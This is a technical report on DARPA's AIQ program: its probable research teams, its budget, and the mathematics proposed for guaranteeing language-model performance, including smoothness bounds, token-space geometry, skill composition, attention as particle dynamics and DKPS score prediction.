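Kitware wrote in December 2025 that AIQ had "a large number of performer teams", so there must be more than these five. Several other groups are plausible members, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The strongest unconfirmed candidate is a joint team from the University of Maryland and New York University. *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* reports that Soheil Feizi and Furong Huang of Maryland and Andrew Wilson of New York University received the money to develop guarantees for language models. They want a model to answer consistently when a user slightly rewords a question, and they are studying what makes models succeed on tasks outside their training. Both aims are very close to AIQ's, and the award is about the same size as SRI's. But the announcement doesn't name the program. The team also works on defending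 models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and this work is less similar to AIQ's goals. The award seems more likely than not to be part of AIQ, but DARPA has other AI programs that could have funded it.

The ICML workshop where Shafto gave his keynote had six organizers: Hu, Montúfar, Nathaniel Bottman, Yaoqing Yang, Yujun Yan and Jaejin Lee. Kitware reported that "several" of them were involved in AIQ. If "several" means at least three and includes both Hu and Montúfar, then at least one of the other four takes part, or at least two if Kitware was not counting its own employee. At least one of these four is therefore probably an AIQ researcher, but Kitware's report doesn't identify which. Yang and Yan both work at Dartmouth College and might belong to the same team.

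Carey Priebe, a statistician at Johns Hopkins University, was connected with the program before it began. In its solicitation, DARPA suggests Lipschitz continuity, a mathematical property that limits how fast a function's output can change with its input, as one promising route to guarantees, and cites a 2023 personal communication from Priebe. DARPA evidently took his advice seriously, but planners often consult people who never receive an award. Priebe also had a paper at the ICML workshop with Merrick Ohata and Hayden Helm, who is associated with the research company Helivan. The paper is weak evidence on its own, because the workshop accepted more than 100 papers and anyone could submit one.

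The evidence is weakest for Galois, a company that does mathematical research on software and security. Galois' *Testing GAI* describes a project to measure the "latent geometry" of generative models, the arrangement of the points that represent information inside them. DARPA's solicitation had suggested geometric methods, and both DARPA and Galois are concerned about models leaking sensitive information. The project is clearly aimed at defense users, but Galois' description doesn't mention DARPA or AIQ, and many other customers might want the same work.

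### What the program costs

DARPA's program page gives no budget for AIQ. Kitware's $3.7 million is the most that DARPA may pay it over three years. When HigherGov captured the contract record in May 2025, the current award was worth about $2.0 million and ran until November 9, 2026, 18 months after the start, which matches AIQ's first phase. The other $1.7 million or so would extend the work to May 9, 2028, which matches the second phase. DARPA had so far formally committed only $893,100.

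The contract is cost plus fixed fee, which means DARPA reimburses Kitware's allowable costs and adds a fee agreed at the start. This suits research because nobody can say in advance exactly how much work a new testing system will need. HigherGov estimates that the contract supports about seven full-time employees.

SRI's $1,768,725 is harder to interpret. It comes to about $590,000 a year if it covers all 36 months, but nearly $1.2 million a year if it covers only the first phase. The two contracts together are worth up to about $5.5 million, and the Harvard, UCLA and Stanford acknowledgments don't include amounts. If DARPA had ten more teams and paid each as much as SRI, the total would be about $23 million, but this only indicates the scale because the number of teams is a guess.

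DARPA told applicants in its travel rules to be ready to host a three-day meeting for 40 participants, which gives another rough idea of the program's size. That number would include government staff and could include several people from each team, so the program could have anywhere from a handful of large teams to a dozen or more small ones.

### The mix of disciplines

Four of the five known performers approach AI in different ways. Pehlevan's funding comes partly from a collaboration on the physics of learning, and he uses a common method in physics, solving a simplified system exactly. Montúfar's paper uses the mathematics of chaos and fractals. Liang is a computer scientist whose group fits laws to measurements of real models, while Kitware builds software to test them. The fifth performer is SRI, whose part in the program is unknown.

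DARPA asked for theorists from several fields, so some of that breadth was inevitable. The theorists' presence isn't evidence that mathematics predicts AI behavior well.

Cognitive and behavioral scientists are harder to find among the known names, although DARPA wanted them for TA2 and Shafto's own research borders on cognitive science. The program may still include some, because Kitware's contract record would not show whether it employs any.

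Universities and theorists are probably overrepresented among the participants known so far. University researchers are fairly easy to identify because they publish early and thank their funders, while a subcontractor that writes code for another team may never appear in a paper or an award notice. Even a researcher who acknowledges the funding can be hard to connect with AIQ if the paper gives only an award number.

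Because so many teams are missing from the list, it can show that a discipline is present but not how common it is. For example, if AIQ had 12 teams and one of the five known teams worked in the style of physics, the share of teams working that way could be anywhere from 8 percent, if none of the other seven did, to 67 percent, if all of them did.

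## The mathematical routes the solicitation proposed

DARPA let its theorists use any mathematics they could defend, but it also named tools it found promising for each capability level. For specific problems, it suggested smoothness conditions, limits on curvature, scaling laws and bounds from information theory. For classes of problems, it suggested inferring a model's hidden skills and looking for places where the local dimension of data changes. For natural classes, it suggested analyzing transformers with optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

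Each tool uses a few test results to support a claim about untested cases by assuming that certain behavior doesn't occur, such as a sudden jump in the score between two similar questions. The resulting guarantee is only as strong as the evidence that this assumption holds for real models.

### Smoothness and curvature

If a model's expected score can change only slowly as a question's wording changes, one test result supports predictions about every question nearby. Lipschitz continuity makes this precise. Let f(x) be the model's expected score on input x, and let d(x, y) be the distance between inputs x and y. Then f is Lipschitz with constant L if, for every pair of inputs,

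|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·d(x, y).

Suppose L = 2 and the model answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time. A rewording at distance 0.05 can change the expected score by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, so the model will answer the reworded version correctly at least 80 percent of the time. This is a worst-case bound because it holds for every rewording within that distance. At distance 0.5, the bound allows a change of 1, which makes it useless because scores only run from 0 to 1.

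To cover a whole region to the same accuracy, an evaluator needs a tested question within 0.05 of every possible one. If the questions vary along a line of length 1, ten evenly spaced tests are enough. If distance is measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate, a unit square takes 100 tests, a unit cube takes 1,000, six dimensions take a million, and 14 take 100 trillion. The method is therefore practical only if the questions vary in very few ways that affect the model's answers.

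The other difficulty is finding L. A finite L always exists for prompts of limited length, because there are only finitely many of them, but it may be enormous. L has to hold for the worst pair of inputs, so testing can only give a lower bound. If a model scores 0.9 on one question and 0.1 on a rewording at distance 0.05, L is at least 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. Even if an evaluator tries a million pairs and never sees a ratio above 2, the next pair could have a ratio of 16.

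Researchers can instead calculate an upper limit from the model's parameters. If one layer of a network stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. But real models have many layers, and with 32 layers that each stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.5, the combined limit is about 430,000. That limit is correct but far too loose, because it allows for every layer stretching the same difference as much as it can. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar bound, showing that the distance between two sets of tokens in a simplified transformer grows at most exponentially with depth. The calculation also requires the model's parameters, and AIQ's eventual goal is to do without them.

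L also depends on how distance is measured. "Now" and "not" differ by one letter, but swapping them can reverse an instruction. A distance based on meaning would probably allow a smaller L, but researchers would have to show that the model behaves similarly on inputs that are close in meaning.

A bound on curvature limits how quickly the slope of the expected score can change, whereas L limits the slope itself. Suppose researchers know that the expected score rises at a rate of 0.4 per unit of distance in some direction, and that this rate can change by at most 8 per unit. For a question at distance 0.05, they would predict a rise of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, with an error of at most ½ × 8 × 0.05² = 0.01. This is much tighter than the Lipschitz bound of 0.1, but it requires knowing both the slope and how fast it can change, and the maximum error quadruples when the distance doubles.

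One route DARPA proposed was "bounding curvature of information manifolds". A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the Earth does to someone walking on it. In an information manifold, each point is a probability distribution, such as a model's probabilities for the next token. If the manifold curves gently, researchers can measure a few points and infer a lot about the points between them. If it has sharp folds, two points can be very close through the surrounding space but far apart along the manifold, so measuring one may be little help in predicting the other.

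### Do token embeddings form a smooth surface?

A language model's first layer converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the token as a point in space. The open model Mistral7B uses 4,096 numbers per token. Many mathematical accounts of language models assume that such points lie on or near a manifold, and researchers can check the geometry directly at the first layer.

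One can estimate the dimension around a token by counting how many other tokens lie within a distance r. Doubling r multiplies the count by four on a flat sheet and by eight in a solid block. The dimension is the slope of the logarithm of the count plotted against the logarithm of r. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) applied this method to three open models. For tokens without digits, the median dimension was 498 in GPT2, whose space has 768 dimensions, but only 10.5 in Llemma7B and 5.6 in Mistral7B, whose spaces both have 4,096. The dimension also varied from token to token, which cannot happen on a single connected manifold. The paper warns that the resulting instability will probably rule out strong guarantees for anyone without detailed knowledge of where the tokens lie.

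That paper had no formal statistical test. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) supplied one in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, and also allowed for a more general shape than a manifold, which they call a fiber bundle. A long, narrow strip of paper is an example. A small circle of radius r drawn on the strip has an area proportional to r². Once the circle is wider than the strip, the area of paper inside it grows roughly in proportion to r, so the slope falls from 2 to 1. The strip looks two-dimensional up close and nearly one-dimensional from far away. Similarly, data can have fine random variation on top of a simpler large-scale pattern.

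The paper's first theorem extends this to any number of dimensions. If the tokens come from a fiber bundle T over a lower-dimensional base S, the volume within distance r of each token at first grows like r raised to the dimension of T. Beyond some radius ρ, the additional volume grows like (r − ρ) raised to the dimension of S. The slope can therefore fall as the radius increases, but it can't rise. The theorem applies only at radii below the "reach" of the surface, a distance that is small wherever the surface bends sharply or nearly touches itself.

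Robinson and his coauthors tested three hypotheses at each token. The first is that the neighborhood is a manifold, and any significant change in slope counts against it. The second is that the neighborhood is a fiber bundle at smaller radii, and the third is that it is one at larger radii. Only a significant rise in slope counts against these two. They rejected a hypothesis when its p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the hypothesis were true, was below 0.001.

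| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fiber bundle rejected, smaller radii | Fiber bundle rejected, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The rejections affect only about one token in a thousand. At a threshold of 0.001, 50,257 uncorrected tests would produce about 50 false rejections by chance, not far below the 68 in GPT2. The paper describes its p-values as accounting for multiple testing. Even if they did not, the smallest p-value in each model would remain significant at roughly the 1 percent level after being multiplied by the number of tokens. One real exception is enough to show that a token space is not a gently curved manifold everywhere, so that conclusion is fairly secure. The exact counts, and the few fiber bundle rejections outside GPT2,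 depend much more on the correction.

Some of the irregular tokens have several meanings or grammatical roles. For example, "affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and the fragment "aunder" can become "launder", which can refer to clothes or money. Some of the irregularities may therefore come from language itself. Training also matters, because Llemma7B and Mistral7B have identical sets of tokens but different irregular ones.

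The test has two important limits. The researchers had to estimate the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, a rejection may mean only that the surface is sharply curved. The dimension also depends heavily on the scale. Llemma7B's median dimension is 11 at larger radii but 4,096, the dimension of the whole space, at smaller ones.

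Robinson and colleagues expect a prompt that contains an irregular token to produce less stable responses than an equivalent prompt without one. They left testing this to later work, and the geometry alone doesn't establish it. A function can change gradually across an irregular point, as height does across the tip of a cone. A transformer computes a continuous function of the token coordinates wherever the tokens lie, so the Lipschitz condition can still hold with a useful L. The results are a bigger problem for arguments that rely on a surface's dimension or curvature. For example, an evaluator who counts the tests needed to cover a region has to know its dimension, and these token spaces have no single dimension.

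A second theorem gives conditions under which irregularities in the input space persist in the output. Let w be the number of tokens in the model's context window, ℓ the number of coordinates per token, and d the dimension of a manifold large enough to contain all the tokens. If someone collects m output tokens, where 2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w, a "generic" transformer preserves the shape of the input space in its output, including any irregularities. For Mistral7B, with w = ℓ = 4,096 and the smaller-radius median of d = 48, 97 output tokens are enough. GPT2 would need 1,038, more than its window of 1,024, so the theorem doesn't apply to it at the smaller-radius estimate of d. With the larger-radius estimates, all four models meet the condition. "Generic" means nearly all possible transformers, and training might produce one of the exceptions.

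DARPA partly funded the 2025 paper, but probably not through AIQ. The only contract the paper names is HR001124C0319, a number from fiscal year 2024. That fiscal year ended about six weeks after AIQ's extended deadline for full proposals, and the AIQ award numbers known so far are all from fiscal year 2025. Sourya Dey, an author of both papers, works at Galois, which connects the company's interest in the geometry of models to DARPA funding.

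A companion paper comes closer to AIQ's goal of working without access to a model's internals. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025), by Robinson, Dey and Taisa Kushner, estimates the dimension around a token from the model's responses to prompts. The researchers compared three ways of collecting responses on 200 of a model's 32,016 tokens and found no large differences in the results. One of the three requires the model's probability for every possible first token of its response, which a company selling access to a model may not reveal.

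### Building tasks from skills

Smoothness helps predict performance only on questions close to the tested ones. A request to translate an email, calculate a fuel ratio and draft an order may be far from every tested question, even if the model has handled each part before. A theory of composition would predict performance on the whole request from performance on its parts.

The simplest theory multiplies the success rates of the steps, which assumes that errors are independent. For five steps at 90 percent each, it predicts a success rate of 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, on the whole task. But a model that misreads the email may get every later step wrong. If errors aren't independent, the overall rate could be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent. The lower limit comes from adding the five error rates. It is more pessimistic than the 59 percent estimate but safer, because it holds however the errors are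 related. To guarantee 90 percent on the whole task without assuming independence, a model would need 98 percent on each step.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use this kind of addition to explain why larger models get better at combining skills. DARPA cited their paper as an example of inferring latent skills. They start from a scaling law for the loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token. For a family of models called Chinchilla, the law is

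loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.61 represents the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the excess loss. For 10 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the excess is about 0.50 and the total is 2.11. If both N and D increase tenfold, the total falls by only 12 percent, to 1.86, but the excess falls by half, to 0.25.

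Arora and Goyal connect the excess loss with misunderstanding. They give the example of city councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". People know that "they" means the councilmen. A model that can't determine which group "they" refers to will predict the following text less well and do badly on a multiple-choice question about who feared violence. Arora and Goyal assume that the average loss on such questions tracks the excess loss within a factor of about 1.1.

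It also assumes that understanding each passage takes k skills drawn at random from a very large set, but it doesn't require a list of those skills. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on passages that need the skill, and a failure on a passage counts against all k skills that the passage needs.

If a model fails on 5 percent of passages, its failure rate on individual skills may differ from 5 percent. The model has trained on text with the same underlying skills, so its failures may be concentrated in some of them. Nobody knows which, so Arora and Goyal's proof has to cover every possible set of failed passages.

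The argument starts by counting the ways to choose which fraction θ of the M passages fail. There are about 2^(M·H), where H = −θ·log₂θ − (1−θ)·log₂(1−θ). For any one of these choices and a group containing a fraction α of the skills, the probability that the group receives a share p of the failures, with p well above α, is about 2^(−M·kθ·K), where K = p·log₂(p/α) + (1−p)·log₂((1−p)/(1−α)). If kθK is larger than H, this probability is so small that, even with so many choices, almost certainly none gives the group that share.

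Suppose each passage needs eight skills and the model fails on 5 percent of passages, so k = 8, θ = 0.05 and H = 0.286. If 20 percent of the skills accounted for 66 percent of the failures, kθK would be 0.287, which is just above H and so rules out such a group. Therefore at least 80 percent of skills have a failure rate of at most 16.5 percent, though the rest could be much worse. This bound is more than three times the 5 percent rate that evenly spread failures would give, because it assumes nothing about where the failures fall.

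The result on combinations follows from joining passages together. For example, a model might fail on 10 percent of passages, while a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, fails on 5 percent. If the passages are joined in random pairs, the larger model fails somewhere in at most 10 percent of the pairs, because it fails on 5 percent of the passages in each half. Each joined passage contains k random pairs of skills, so the same counting argument gives the larger model the same guarantee for pairs of skills as the smaller model had for single skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four skills, and a third to groups of eight.

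If there are 10,000 skills, they can form about 10³² groups of eight, far more than could appear in a training set of 10¹³ tokens. A model that is competent at most of these groups must therefore handle many combinations that were not in its training data. This would be the kind of generalization AIQ aims to guarantee, but the argument assumes that text mixes skills at random. In real text, some skills often appear together and others rarely do.

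The theory has other gaps for AIQ. It covers most skills without identifying which, so a supply officer can't use it to confirm that a model is good at fuel ratios. It applies to text like the training text and to multiple-choice questions about that text, but the officer wants the model to write an order. It also requires the excess loss, which nobody can calculate from text alone because it depends on how unpredictable human writing is. If the true value of the first term were 1.71 instead of 1.61, the larger model above would have an excess of 0.15 instead of 0.25. Finally, the results are lower limits on competence, which can be correct but still far from meeting AIQ's 5 percent target.

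Later papers study skills more directly. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (September 2024) examines whether models can learn to combine skills from examples of combinations. DARPA was one of its funders, but the paper doesn't name a program and came out before AIQ was due to start. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) examines the order in which models learn, which it calls an "implicit curriculum". Such an order could fill a gap in Arora and Goyal's theory, which can't predict how fast the loss falls in separate areas such as mathematics or finance.

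### Transformers as moving particles

Choosing an architecture before training requires a theory that derives something about a model's behavior from its design alone. Geshkovski and colleagues try to develop such a theory by treating the tokens in a prompt as particles that move as they pass through a transformer's layers.

Each token is a point on a sphere with radius 1, and depth in the network plays the role of time. The points move because of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses the other tokens in the prompt to update each one. Let ⟨x, y⟩ be the similarity of two points, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are on opposite sides of the sphere. Token i gives token j the weight

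Aᵢⱼ = exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) / Σₖ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xₖ⟩),

then moves along the sphere toward the weighted average of all the tokens. The number β controls how selective attention is. At β = 1, a token with similarity 0.8 gets about 2.2 times the weight of a token with similarity 0. At β = 5, it gets about 55 times the weight.

Because every token moves toward the tokens most like it, the tokens gather in clusters. In three or more dimensions, for any β and almost any starting positions, they all eventually converge to a single point. When the space has at least as many dimensions as the prompt has tokens, they converge exponentially fast, though the guaranteed rate can be very slow if β is large.

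The whole process can be worked out by hand in one special case, where n tokens start at right angles to one another and β = 0, so that every token gets equal weight. Every pair of tokens then has the same similarity at time t, and solving the paper's equation shows that it is (e^(2t) − 1)/(e^(2t) + n − 1). For 512 tokens, the similarity is 0.01 at t = 1, 0.09 at t = 2, 0.44 at t = 3, 0.85 at t = 4 and 0.98 at t = 5. The formula predicts how quickly the tokens become almost indistinguishable without using any trained parameters. A designer could use such a prediction to choose a network's depth if someone worked out how many real layers correspond to one unit of t.

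A real language model whose tokens had all merged would be useless, because it would have lost the differences between them. Geshkovski and colleagues explain the discrepancy by how long merging takes. In their simulations, the tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge very slowly, so a network of ordinary depth may stop while several clusters remain. They could not prove this when they wrote the paper, but they did see clusters form in a real model, ALBERT XLarge v2, when they fed it a paragraph from Wikipedia. The tokens had become much more alike by the 24th and last layer, and they clustered further when the researchers extended the network to 48 layers. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one paragraph and one older model, which unusually uses the same parameters in every layer.

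The theory greatly simplifies transformers. A real transformer runs several attention calculations in parallel in each layer, but the basic theory includes only one. It also omits the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and which the researchers describe as critically important in practice. It lets every token attend to every other, whereas text-generating models normally let a token attend only to earlier ones.

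Attention in a real transformer also uses three trained matrices. Two of them, called query and key, determine how much one token attends to another. The third, called value, determines what the token receives. The simplest version of the theory replaces all three with the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Some of the clustering results hold for any fixed query and key matrices, so they don't depend on how those two are trained, but they still require the value matrix to be the identity. Reversing its sign makes tokens repel one another instead of attracting. Training can therefore change the behavior that the theory is supposed to predict.

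Mathematicians can replace the separate tokens with a distribution of mass over the sphere and apply optimal transport, which measures the distance between two distributions by the least effort needed to rearrange one into the other. In a slightly altered version of attention, the distribution always moves in the direction that increases a certain energy fastest. This energy is highest when all the mass gathers at one point and lowest when it is spread evenly. Mathematicians can then study where the tokens may end up without following every layer.

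Ordinary attention doesn't quite fit this description under the usual transport distance, though Geshkovski and colleagues show that it does under a modified one. DARPA also cited Sander, Ablin, Blondel and Peyré's *Sinkformers* (2022), which changes the transformer instead of the distance. In ordinary attention, the weights each token gives add up to 1, but the weights a token receives can add up to much more. A Sinkformer also makes the weights each token receives add up to 1, which restores the connection with energy.

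Researchers have since extended the particle theory. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2024) addresses the long-lived clusters that the original paper could not explain. Polyanskiy and Rigollet, who co-wrote the original paper, returned to clustering with Shi Chen and Zhengjiang Lin in *Quantitative clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2025). A mean-field theory replaces the finite set of tokens with a smooth distribution. The classical guarantee for this substitution is weak in high dimensions. For n randomly placed tokens in d dimensions, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d−1)), so halving it in 4,096 dimensions would take 2⁴⁰⁹⁵ times as many tokens. Other ways of measuring the error avoid this problem in some cases.

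*Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (2026) adds perceptrons, the components of the missing feed-forward layers. A theory that includes them would be much closer to a real transformer, but it would still have to connect token positions to task scores before it could help anyone choose a model. If it ignored training, it would also describe Llama and Phi-2 in nearly the same way.

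## Predicting a model's score from its answers

Researchers can also predict a model's score from its answers alone. Carey Priebe, Hayden Helm and colleagues do this with the data kernel perspective space (DKPS), a map on which each model's position depends on how it answers a fixed set of questions. If models close together on the map tend to have similar benchmark scores, a new model's position can help predict its score. The method needs no access to a model's internals, which suits AIQ's eventual goal, and it captures the effects of training because training shapes the answers. However, it requires other models whose scores are already available.

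### From answers to a map

*Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (Helm, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for n models that each answer m questions r times. A separate program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of p numbers, and the researchers average each model's r embeddings for each question. Each model i then has a table X̄ᵢ with m rows, one per question, and p columns.

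The distance between two models is

Dᵢⱼ = ‖X̄ᵢ − X̄ⱼ‖ / √m,

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all the squared differences between the two tables. (Some of the papers scale this differently, which for a fixed set of questions only enlarges or shrinks the map.) The last step is multidimensional scaling, which takes the table of distances and looks for n points, in a space with few dimensions, that are those distances apart. In the same way, someone could draw a map of a country's cities from a table of the distances between them. The map might come out rotated or mirrored, but this doesn't affect the predictions.

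Suppose there are two questions, and the embedding turns each answer into a single number. Model A's answers average 0 on both questions, model B's average 1, and model C's average 3. (B might have produced 0.8 and 1.2 on two tries at the first question.) The distance from A to B is √((1² + 1²)/2) = 1. The distance from B to C is 2 and from A to C is 3, so the three models fit on a line at 0, 1 and 3.

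If A scored 0.60 on a benchmark and B scored 0.65, the score rises by 0.05 per unit of distance. Extending the line to C gives 0.60 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.75.

This prediction could easily be wrong. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so we can't tell from A and B whether the score levels off beyond B. C's answers might differ from the others because they are longer or more polite, not because they are better. The two questions might be about fuel ratios when the benchmark is about law. Small errors in position also matter. If B's true position is 0.8, the slope is 0.0625 and the prediction for C becomes 0.79.

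The Lipschitz condition, for which DARPA's solicitation credits Priebe, is a weaker assumption than a straight line, so it gives a range of possible scores instead of a single score. Here it limits how much the score can change per unit of distance between models, instead of between questions. C is 2 units from B, which scores 0.65. With a limit of 0.05 per unit, C's score must be between 0.55 and 0.75. With a limit of 0.1, the range widens to 0.45 to 0.85.

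### How accurately answers locate a model

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a finite number of answers gives only an estimate of a model's position. Its true position is the one researchers would calculate from its exact average answer to every question. The theorem in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) gives conditions under which the estimates converge to the true positions, apart from a rotation or shift of the whole map, as the number of repeats of each question grows without limit. The theorem doesn't give the error for a particular number of repeats, such as ten.

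Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, filled that gap. They first posted the paper in November 2025 and revised it the following June. In the revised version, the position error is at most

K · (a·n/√(mr) + Γ/r),

with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of models grows. Γ is an upper limit on how much a model's answers to one question vary. The number a depends on the size and spread of the embedded answers. K depends on the number of dimensions and on how clearly the models differ along the weakest one.

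With a, Γ and K set to 1, the bound for 10 models, 100 questions and 4 repeats is 10/20 + 1/4 = 0.75. Quadrupling the questions lowers it to 0.5, and quadrupling the repeats lowers it to about 0.31. Either change raises the number of answers from 4,000 to 16,000. Repeats help more because they shrink both terms, while extra questions shrink only the first. Adding models increases the first term, so if the set of questions is fixed, the number of repeats must grow faster than the square of the number of models for the error to vanish.

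The theorem requires the embedded answers to stay within fixed limits and their averages to have a roughly bell-shaped distribution without heavy tails. The true map must keep the same number of dimensions as more models are added. The noise must also be less than half the signal in the weakest dimension, because otherwise random variation could hide a real difference between models.

Acharyya and colleagues tested the bound on simulated answers and on Gemma, a small open model from Google. For Gemma, they asked two questions and used 5,623 answers to each to stand in for a model's full range of answers. As the number of models on the map rose from 8 to 35, the error fell from 0.0133 to 0.0064 and the bound fell from 0.1054 to 0.0101. The error stayed below the bound every time. Even the map of eight models used about 300 repeats of each question.

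These tests support the predicted trend better than they support the size of the bound. The formula for *a* contains a constant *C* that the theorem doesn't specify, and the researchers set it to 0.0005 in the simulation. Their proof seems to require a *C* above 1, which would make the first term at least 2,000 times larger and the bound useless for maps of this size.

Public benchmark records usually contain only one answer per question, which can be enough if the model ran at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Repeated answers would then be identical, so one answer gives the exact average, with no error from random variation. However, the resulting position describes the model at temperature zero, and people may use the model at a higher temperature.

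### Positions without scores

Knowing a model's exact position may not be enough to predict its score. In 2024, Helm and colleagues proved that a predictor trained on estimated positions eventually performs as well as one trained on the true positions, if the predictor and the measure of error are continuous and rotating the map doesn't change the predictions. They did not establish how well the true positions predict the property of interest. If the questions are irrelevant to a benchmark, repeating them more times will make the map very precise but won't help predict the score.

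*Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (Browder, Duh and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. The researchers studied machine translations from English into Zulu, which developers might use as training data because human translations are scarce. They treated the human translations of 1,000 sentences as one point on the map. They added ten points for translations the system made in separate runs, and ten for the alternatives it ranked first to tenth in a single run. The lower-ranked alternatives varied more and tended to lie farther from the system's usual output. Short sentences had larger average errors and more variation than long ones.

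In another test, the researchers picked four English sentences at random and found the ten unfamiliar sentences closest to the middle of the group. If translation preserved the arrangement, the ten machine translations would fall inside the area enclosed by the four human translations. Over 500 trials, an average of 5.5 of the ten did.

The general guarantee behind this work, the 2024 convergence theorem, concerns positions. The experiments describe the synthetic sentences but set no limit on how well a translation system trained on them would perform. Browder and colleagues call the work a first step. No AIQ funding has been shown for them, the 2024 papers or the concentration bounds.

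### A theorem about scores

*Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) acknowledges funding from DARPA's "Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) award number HR00112520026". This is much stronger evidence that Priebe and Helm take part in the program than their workshop paper was, though it doesn't show which of their organizations holds the award.

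Their theorem covers a simple predictor that gives a new model the score of its nearest neighbor on the map. Suppose every estimated position is within c of the true one, and the estimated distance to the neighbor is δ. The true distance is then at most δ + 2c, since both positions can be off by c. If scores change by at most γ per unit of distance, the prediction is off by at most γ(δ + 2c).

For example, if γ = 0.05, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the error is at most 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. This is within AIQ's target if the target means five percentage points. If γ = 0.5 and the other values stay the same, the error could be as large as 45 points. Helm and colleagues assume that some finite γ exists but don't calculate one, so the theorem doesn't give a numerical guarantee for any real model.

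This assumption is hardest to defend when there are few questions. Helm and colleagues used 1,000 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice medical questions. Two models that choose the same options on 16 of them occupy the same point on a map made from those 16. The assumption then requires them to score the same on all 1,000, but they could easily differ on the other 984. Helm and colleagues accept that with only some of the questions the assumption will hold "in a probabilistic sense", which is weaker than what the theorem assumes.

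The theorem also assumes that the reference models are varied enough for a new model to have a close neighbor. Given both assumptions and enough reference models and repeats, the nearest-neighbor prediction beats the sample score, which is the new model's own score on the few questions it has answered. The theorem doesn't specify how many models or repeats are needed, so 95 models may or may not be enough.

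This predictor also cannot give a new model a higher score than the best reference model has. In the example with A, B and C, it would predict 0.65 for C however good C was. Helm and colleagues point out that most people evaluate models that are not the best available, or check that a modified model has not become worse. But an accurate prediction would be especially valuable for a new leading model, and the predicted score for such a model is certain to be too low.

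### Tests on stored answers

Helm and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks and up to 95 models from HELM-Lite, a public collection of benchmark results that includes the models' answers. For each test they hid a whole family of models, such as every version of Llama, so that the prediction couldn't rely on closely related models. For each of 1,024 random sets of questions, they made a map with eight dimensions, fitted a linear formula to the reference models' scores and used it to predict the hidden models' scores.

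The table gives the average error in points on a 100-point scale. "Average of others" means predicting the reference models' average score without asking the new model anything.

| Benchmark | Average of others | Sample score, 1 question | DKPS, 1 question | Sample score, 16 | DKPS, 16 | Sample score, 64 | DKPS, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | 9.3 | 46.2 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
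| MedQA (medicine) | 13.1 | 42.9 | 11.7 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| WMT-14 (translation) | 4.9 | 14.4 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 23.4 | 35.3 | 14.7 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

Much of DKPS's advantage with a single question, where it looks strongest, comes from knowing what other models usually score. On LegalBench, its error with one question was 9.0 points, hardly better than the 9.3 points from using the other models' average score as the prediction. Helm and colleagues report that DKPS can cut the number of questions needed by a factor of more than ten. On LegalBench, DKPS with one question is more accurate than the model's score on a sample of 16, but so is the other models' average, which doesn't require asking the model any questions.

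The results for 16 questions are better evidence that the map itself is useful. On LegalBench and WMT-14, DKPS had little more than half the error of either simple method. It also worked well on MedQA, though with 64 questions it was only slightly more accurate than the sample score.

On MATH, the sample score was slightly better at 16 questions and much better at 64. This may be partly because the researchers used a general text embedding for MATH, which might place two long solutions close together even if one ends in 12 and the other in 13. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they recorded which option each model chose.

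They also tried mixing the two predictions, giving the sample score a weight equal to the fraction of the benchmark the model had answered. This usually worked at least as well as DKPS alone. With 64 of the 437 MATH questions, however, the sample score got a weight of only 15 percent, and the mixture's error was 6.1 points, compared with 3.9 for the sample score alone.

The choice of questions matters most when there are few of them. Helm and colleagues therefore suggest drawing many random sets and keeping the one whose map best explains the reference models' scores. This needs no new answers, and in a test with eight mathematics questions, the chosen set did better than the average random set.

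On MedQA with 64 questions, DKPS had an average error of 3.9 points. If the errors followed a bell curve centered on zero, about 31 percent of the predictions would still miss AIQ's target of being within five points. The theorem doesn't cover these predictions because it applies to nearest neighbors. The experiment used a linear formula, which the researchers chose for its smaller errors.

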